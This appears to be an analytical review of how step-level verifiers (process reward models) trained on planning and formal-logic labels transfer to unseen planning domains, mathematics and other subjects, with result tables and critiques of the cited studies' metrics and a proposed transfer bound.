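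A program gave each training step one of five scores, from 0 for an illegal action to 1 for an optimal one, using an optimal planner to grade the legal actions.

The test was to find the first wrong step in a sequence, or to say that there was none. Pisano and Navigli's F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates: how often the verifier finds the first error in a faulty sequence, and how often it passes a correct one. These are the results in per cent on new problems from the training domains and on Rooms:

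| Verifier | Familiar: errors found | Familiar: correct passed | Familiar: F1 | Rooms: errors found | Rooms: correct passed | Rooms: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before tuning | 32.5 | 68.2 | 44.0 | 9.5 | 100.0 | 17.3 |
| The same, tuned on planning data | 99.1 | 86.0 | 92.1 | 83.1 | 98.9 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths labels only | 49.4 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 46.9 | 99.5 | 63.7 |
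| Llama 3.1 8B, maths and planning labels | 99.2 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 75.7 | 82.9 | 79.1 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Alibaba's process reward model for mathematics, accepted almost everything in Rooms before tuning, so its perfect score on correct sequences meant little. Another model trained on maths labels accepted every correct sequence in both tests, but found only 0.8% of the errors in the familiar domains and none in Rooms.

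A third verifier, Skywork-PRM-7B, passed no correct sequences. It still found 14.7% of the first errors in Rooms, as did a verifier trained on different maths labels, which also passed no correct sequences. A verifier that always called the first step wrong would get the same score if about a seventh of the faulty sequences had their first error there.

The tuned Qwen model's F1 is only two points lower in Rooms than in the familiar domains. It passed more of the correct sequences in Rooms, but the share of faulty sequences in which it failed to find the first error rose from 0.9% to 16.9%. Suppose a generator's plans were like these sequences and 40% of them were valid. If the verifier accepted every faulty plan whose first error it failed to find, its precision would be about 98% in the familiar domains and 80% in Rooms. These are lower limits, because the verifier still rejects a faulty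 plan when it picks the wrong step as the first error.

After training on planning data, Llama found many more errors in Rooms, but it also rejected 17% of the correct sequences, up from 0.5%.

### How unfamiliar was Rooms?

Rooms is a new domain, but it is fairly similar to the training domains. It combines movement with a resource that gets used up. One training domain already has a robot visiting places on a grid, and another has spanners that wear out after one or two uses. The same pipeline also generated the English text of the Rooms problems and steps from fixed templates, so the wording was in a familiar style. Rooms is also only one domain, and the result could have been much better or worse on another.

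Renaming the objects and actions would be a useful check. Belcamino and colleagues' generator wrote no valid plans in unseen domains, and even in familiar domains, changing the wording or notation without changing the meaning lowered its performance by more than 10%. Pisano and Navigli's verifier did far better in an unseen domain than that generator. This suggests that judging steps may carry over to new domains more easily than writing plans, but the generator was also about a quarter of the verifier's size.

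The mistakes in the test also differ from those a generator makes. The program graded random actions but always took an optimal action to reach the next state, so every state it used lies on an efficient route to the goal. A real generator strays from efficient routes, so its verifier has to judge actions in states that an optimal planner would never visit.

Rooms should be a good test of whether a verifier detects that the goal has become unreachable, since a broken door can't be repaired. The label for an unreachable goal was one of the rarest in training, because in most of the domains the goal can be reached from almost any state. Pisano and Navigli don't give results for each kind of error or say which of the five scores count as wrong, so the high F1 could come mainly from catching illegal moves.

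### Five more unseen domains

*ACPBench* (2024) shows how much transfer can vary between domains. The paper fine-tuned Granite, an eight-billion-parameter IBM model, on questions about eight planning domains and tested it on five others. Each question includes an English description of the domain, so the model can read some of the rules rather than remember them.

On yes-or-no questions about whether an action is legal, the tuned model scored 98.75% in the training domains and 74% in the unseen ones. On questions about whole plans it scored 100% and 80%. Before tuning, all four scores were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With ten questions per domain and skill, the unseen domains came out like this:

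| Unseen domain | Legal actions: before | Legal actions: after | Whole plans: before | Whole plans: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot (trucks and crates) | 50% | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Goldminer | 70% | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Satellite | 70% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Swap (people trading items) | 20% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| ALFWorld | 40% | 90% | 50% | 70% |

(The last column averages 76%, not the 80% in the paper's summary.)

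The drop in Satellite is only three questions, so it may be chance. Even so, an average of 74% is weak evidence that the verifier works in any particular domain. A user with a new domain would need to get some plans labelled to find out whether it works there.

Bigger models without special training did at least as well as the trained verifiers in the unseen domains. GPT-4o scored 96% on legal actions and 80% on whole plans, and GPT-4o mini scored 94% and 84%. Pisano and Navigli compare their verifiers only with others of about the same size, so their results don't show whether a small trained verifier beats asking a current large model to check the plan.

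### From planning to mathematics and medicine

Everyday plans are much further from Blocksworld than Rooms is. Nobody has tested Pisano and Navigli's verifiers on everyday plans, but they did test them on written solutions in mathematics and other subjects. Apart from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was already a verifier, they trained each model once on maths labels alone and once with an equal amount of planning data added. PRM800k contains solutions whose steps people marked good, neutral or bad. Math-Shepherd labels a step by how often a language model reaches the right answer from it. These are the average F1 scores:

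| Starting model and maths labels | Mathematics: without planning data | Mathematics: with | Other subjects: without | Other subjects: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 73.6 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| Qwen, PRM800k | 60.6 | 62.9 | 27.6 | 33.5 |
| Llama, PRM800k | 46.9 | 49.3 | 25.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 44.0 | 4.6 | 18.4 |

Pisano and Navigli report an average improvement of 13.4% in mathematics. That is the mean of four relative gains, and most of it comes from the Math-Shepherd model, which improved by 45% from a very low starting score. The strongest verifier hardly changed. The gains in other subjects (biology, physics, medicine, chemistry and logic) are more consistent, though the scores remain low.

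Some of these gains come from the verifier rejecting more solutions. In medicine, the Llama model found the first error in 24.9% of faulty solutions, up from 14.0%, but passed only 61.9% of correct ones, down from 84.4%. F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, rose from 24.0 to 35.5 because it depends heavily on the lower rate. The ordinary average fell from 49% to 43%. A system that used this verifier to filter answers would discard many more correct ones.

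The improvement on grade-school mathematics looks real, because the same model found 58.5% of first errors instead of 45.9% and also accepted slightly more correct solutions. On olympiad problems, it found slightly more errors but accepted fewer correct solutions, and its F1 score fell.

Pisano and Navigli also read 100 cases. They think that because planning makes preconditions explicit, planning data helps a verifier notice when a solution sets up the problem wrongly, for example by assuming a restriction that isn't there. That's plausible, but adding the planning data also doubled the training data, and they didn't test adding the same amount of other data.

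Planning data alone transferred poorly. A Qwen model trained only on planning steps scored 84.0 on Rooms, better than the version also trained on PRM800k (80.7), but only 18.4 in mathematics. The templates probably explain part of this, since the model saw no reasoning in ordinary prose during its verifier training.

### Do five grades work better than two?

Pisano and Navigli recommend training a verifier to predict a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, based on results with maths labels. With PRM800k's three grades, a verifier that predicted the score had an F1 of 60.6 in mathematics, against 56.5 for a published model that merged the neutral and good grades. For Llama the difference was smaller, 46.9 against 45.3. With Math-Shepherd, which they treat as having only two labels, the two methods scored about the same (30.4 and 30.6).

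Keeping a middle grade seems to help somewhat when the data have one. The experiment doesn't test whether the five planning grades help, because no model was trained on the same planning steps labeled only as legal or illegal. Grades could matter more for re-ranking, where the system must choose between several legal plans, than for finding the first wrong step.

### Labels from logic programs and errors from real models

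A formal checker can also label mistakes that a language model actually made. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama and Qwen, write solutions to formal logic problems. Qwen also wrote formal proofs for maths word problems. Two programs, Z3 and Isabelle, then checked every step. Suppose a model writes that C must be true because B is true and A implies B. Z3 looks for a case in which those premises hold but C is false. It finds one, so it marks the step wrong. Half of the resulting 40,000 steps were right and half were wrong.

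Kamoi and colleagues fine-tuned verifiers on these steps and tested them on ordinary written mathematics. They measured how often a verifier scores a correct step higher than a wrong one; guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning raised this rate from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. The measure doesn't depend on a threshold, so the verifiers can't have improved on it just by becoming stricter.

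They then used the verifiers for re-ranking, choosing the best of seven solutions. The share of correct choices, in per cent, was:

| Task | Llama, untuned | Llama, tuned | Qwen, untuned | Qwen, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written logic | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| General knowledge | 56.8 | 54.8 | 58.0 | 60.4 |
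| Timelines, tracking objects and sorting | 74.0 | 80.0 | 69.7 | 70.7 |

In mathematics, a ten-point improvement in judging steps raised final accuracy by less than two points. Similarly, better rankings of database queries improved the final answers only a little. On the tasks least like the training data, Llama gained a lot overall and Qwen very little. The task closest to planning is tracking where each object is after a series of swaps. Llama rose from 90% to 96% on this task, and Qwen from 89.2% to 90%. A newer and stronger four-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.7 points on average across five benchmarks.

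Mixing kinds of training data improved results on unfamiliar tasks but not on familiar ones. Llama scored 46.0% on one of the written logic tests when trained on formal logic alone, and 41.2% when its training also included proofs. On the three unfamiliar tasks in that comparison, the mixture did better than either kind alone. For plans, this would favour training a verifier on many domains if the target domain is unknown, and on the target domain alone if labelled examples from it are available.

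The tuned verifier was also sometimes too strict. In one maths solution, it marked down a step for rounding 5.444... to 5.44, which made no difference to the answer. Similar strictness would be a nuisance with household plans, because they leave out many steps that people take for granted.

Pisano and Navigli did not run an equivalent of the best-of-seven test. In all their experiments, including those in the appendices, the verifier judges existing sequences. No planner uses its scores to choose, reject or repair a plan, so it is unknown how a verifier that scores 90.3 in Rooms would affect finished plans.

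### A mathematical bound on transfer

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain why verifiers trained on formal labels work elsewhere. Their main theorem says that, with high probability:

error on new tasks ≤ error on training data + share of wrong labels + D + 2DL + terms for model complexity and sample size

D measures how far the new steps differ from the training steps, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. L measures how much the verifier's score can change when its input changes slightly. An exact checker brings the share of wrong labels close to zero, and more data shrinks the last terms, but neither reduces D. If a verifier trained on block-stacking judges a medical argument, D is close to 1. The theorem then guarantees only that the error is at most about 100%, which is true of any verifier.

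The experiments don't support the theorem well either. When D rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the bound should rise by at least 0.25 if nothing else changes, but the reported bound rises by only 0.084. The same results list an error of 0.082 alongside an accuracy of 78.6%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Even a correct bound of this kind would miss the case that matters most for plans, where a verifier can judge plans in a domain that shares no steps with its training data. A verifier could do this if it had learned to read a domain's rules and compare each action with the current state, but D would be 1 however well it worked.
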